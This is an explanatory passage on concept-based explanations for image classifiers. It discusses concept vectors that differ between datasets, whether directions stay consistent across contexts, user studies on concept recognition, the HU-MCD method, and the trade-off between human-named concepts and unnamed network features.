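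### One word, several directions

Conversely, a concept that starts from a word may not correspond to any single feature in the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one scene classifier using two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. They also used both collections to label 123 of the classifier's neurons, and 60 got very different labels, including one that was "pool table" in ADE20k and "horse" in Pascal.

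They also fitted a concept activation vector for each of 32 concepts, separately in each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for a concept were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. This can happen because many different directions can separate the same images when a layer has hundreds of activations. The difference matters more for counterfactual queries than for detection, because the queries move the activations along the vector. Two people who ask about "box" using vectors from different collections could change the classifier's activations in almost unrelated ways and get different answers.

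The images in the two collections differ in many respects. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, varied the context more deliberately. They asked whether a network represents the change from two to three in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. For each context, they did the following:

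1. Pair each image of "two" with a similar image of "three", choosing the pairs that minimise the total distance between embeddings.
2. Subtract one embedding from the other in each pair.
3. Compare each difference with the average of the other differences in that context, using cosine similarity.
4. Compare the average difference from one context with the individual differences in another.
5. Check whether the similarities are higher than for random pairs of images.

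They repeated this for nine other changes, using 46 vision models in all. The table gives the share of tests in which the direction was significantly more consistent than chance.

| Change | Within a context | Between contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
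| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The models nearly always had a consistent direction within a context, but that direction carried over to another context only about half the time. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that "dog to horse" and "young to old" carry over well because their visual cues, such as body shape and wrinkles, look similar in every context. By contrast, a handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share almost no visual cues.

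The type of model also matters. For "two to three", a model trained on class labels showed no detectable link in 8 of the 12 comparisons between contexts, while CLIP showed one in all 12. Training on captions may help, since captions can use the same word for very different pictures. But CLIP's similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29 between contexts, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them, so the links can be statistically significant without CLIP having one direction for "three".

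The pairs are approximate, because two handwritten digits also differ in slant and stroke width. Some contexts had 30 images per category, so the test may have missed weak links. A model could also represent "three" consistently in some way other than a straight direction. Even so, the results suggest that methods that fit a direction to example photos may fail in new contexts. If all the examples of "dirty" show kitchens, a query about a dirty carpet may change the wrong thing.

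### Which concepts people can recognise and use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and showed each ten images. Most participants marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present, and the program used their answers to calculate scores for four classes. The others saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts. Everyone then chose which class they thought the model would predict.

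| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People took longer and missed more concepts as the list grew. Accuracy in the last column hardly changed and was barely better than with example images, which took the least time. The researchers had selected images whose concept scores would give the model's class if people marked every concept correctly, so people's mistakes in recognising concepts caused the errors.

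Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of people's preferences. When participants chose between explanations that varied in accuracy and number of concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. The recognition test did not go beyond 32, and performance had already dropped at 16, so 32 does not mark a sudden failure. Many concept lists in use are far longer than 32. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts, and even AnyBottle's shortest list exceeds the limit, with 34.

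How a method finds its concepts also affects whether people recognise them. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a method that needs no concept labels. It cuts images of a class into segments using the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects and their parts. It then runs each segment through the classifier with the rest of the image masked, and treats each group of segments that produce similar activations as a concept.

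Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with two earlier methods, ACE and MCD. Like HU-MCD, ACE groups image segments, but it pads and resizes them, which can distort the classifier's response. MCD groups the activations at individual image positions without segmenting the image first. Forty-one people each saw 15 images with one region highlighted. For each image, they chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to, based on ten example segments per concept. They also marked the concepts they could recognise and described them in one or two words.

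| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions assigned correctly | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts recognised | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD's lead is large, but the study covers only ten classes, and the researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%. The results also show that a single question is not enough. People recognised half of MCD's concepts but could rarely tell which one a new region belonged to, because many concepts in a class looked alike. Counting only concepts that a participant described differently from the others on the same screen lowers the recognition rate to 38% for MCD and 61% for HU-MCD.

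HU-MCD probably succeeds because the Segment Anything Model, which it uses to divide images into segments, was trained on outlines that people had drawn or checked. It therefore needs no concept labels, partly because the segments already reflect how people divide up a scene. Relying on them builds in the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues showed to be necessary. Segmentation works best for concepts that are parts or objects, since outlining a zebra's flank, for example, does not separate its stripes from its colour or shape.

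The study tested whether people could recognise concepts, not whether they could predict the classifier's output. A concept can be easy to recognise and still mislead people about the network, as with CRAFT's explanations for two species of fox.

### The changes people make themselves

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) compared counterfactuals made by people with those made by programs. They asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 misclassified handwritten digits so that the classifier would label each one correctly. For example, a student might see a 5 that the classifier had labelled 3. Half the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. The researchers then ran four counterfactual methods on the same digits.

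Three of the four methods changed the digits significantly less than people did, even people told to change as little as possible. The fourth, Revise, generates a new image with a VAE. Its changes were about as large as people's by one measure of distance and larger by the other, but its digits often remained ambiguous to the classifier. The classifier's average confidence in the intended class was 0.94 for the digits people edited, 0.33 for Revise and 0.59 to 0.66 for the other methods. People's digits also looked more like typical members of the intended class.

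A pilot study with five people and 30 doodles gave similar results. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. The methods changed pixels in ways that were hard to see, except Revise, which produced no answer.

Some of the difference comes from the task, because asking people to help the classifier encourages them to draw a clear 5, whereas most of the methods stop soon after the label changes. Delaney and colleagues also averaged everyone's versions of an image before comparing them with the methods' versions, which may have made the human edits look more typical. Averaging can't explain why the human edits were larger, because the averaged image is never further from the original than the mean distance of the individual versions.

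The rotor blade example suggests that people do make small changes, but judge their size by parts rather than pixels. Adding one part can be a single step in a concept code and a large change in the image. This favours concept-based counterfactuals over pixel-based ones, provided that the concepts include parts like rotor blades. But people's edits show how they think a helicopter should look, and they had no information about how the classifier worked. If it recognised helicopters by a patch of empty background, an explanation based on rotor blades would seem natural but be wrong.

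### Human words or unnamed features

Researchers must therefore choose whether to restrict explanations to concepts that people have words for or also include unnamed features that the network uses.

A counterfactual query specifies a change, and the person asking and the person checking the answer need to understand that change in the same way. HU-MCD's concepts were much easier to tell apart than MCD's, which supports starting from human categories. Domain experts may also want explanations in the terms they already use. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* goes furthest in this direction. Its program, FLUENT, explains each image with a rule that experts have written and highlights the rule's concepts in the image. For a concept that should be absent, such as dense hair on a bee's hind legs, FLUENT shows another photo in which the concept is present.

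This is a sensible way to teach someone what the words mean, though the paper includes no study with users. It also shows how much the words can miss. For all 12 networks tested, the class implied by the selected rule was 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate on photos of bees than the classifier's label. One network labelled 99.7% of the bees correctly, but only 85.8% of the rules selected for its photos implied the right class. FLUENT's average confidence in those rules was 0.967.

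The gap doesn't prove that the classifiers relied on features without names, because FLUENT uses separate concept detectors trained on carefully chosen photos, and a bee's hind legs may be hidden in field photos. A comparison on artificial images is more suggestive. Two versions of the same network, trained differently, both classified images with over 94% accuracy. Detectors built on their features identified the experts' concepts with 93.3% accuracy for one version and 56.9% for the other. The second version could evidently classify the images without representing the concepts in a form that was easy to detect. It may have used the backgrounds, a possibility the paper did not rule out.

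Ramaswamy and colleagues provide further evidence that networks may not use named concepts. They compared how easily models learn concepts and classes, using a score that adjusts for how common each category is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in its explanation scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"). A network seems unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first detecting screen doors if it is much worse at detecting screen doors. The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because the classifier had trained on them directly. But if the network never needed to learn "screen door", that concept would still explain its predictions badly.

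A fixed vocabulary also causes problems because the program will usually find some combination of words that fits, even if the right word is missing. This may be how "plaything" and "road" ended up in the explanation for a hockey arena, and "jacket" in the one for a satellite image of a field. Searching without a word list can reveal concepts the list omits. For "tailed frog", HU-MCD found a concept consisting of human hands, presumably because people often hold frogs when photographing them. Few people would have listed hands as a frog attribute, but the concept was easy to name once found, so it is evidence against fixed lists rather than against human words.

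The two approaches can be combined. Suppose that a classifier computes

score = 3 × stripes + 2 × r − 2

and outputs "zebra" above zero, where r is a feature that nobody can name. In one photo r is 0.5, and in another it is 1.5. Both photos show stripes.

| Photo | Score with stripes | Score without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| r = 1.5 | 4 | 1 |

Removing the stripes changes the first photo's label but not the second's. An explanation with "stripes" as its only concept would have to give the same answer for both. If the program keeps r and holds it fixed, it can answer correctly for each photo, and a person can see that something other than stripes kept the second label the same.

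HU-MCD already keeps such a remainder. It represents each concept as a set of directions in the classifier's activations and assigns everything at right angles to them to the remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder then add up exactly to the class score. In an example in the paper's overview diagram, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66, which would leave about a third of the total to the remainder.

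However, holding the remainder fixed gives the right answer only if the remainder contains no information about stripes. Directions at right angles can still respond to the same property, and Sonthalia and colleagues found that networks often have separate directions for the same change in different contexts. If the "stripes" concept covers only one of these directions, removing it leaves the others in place, and the classifier may keep outputting "zebra" because it still detects stripes.
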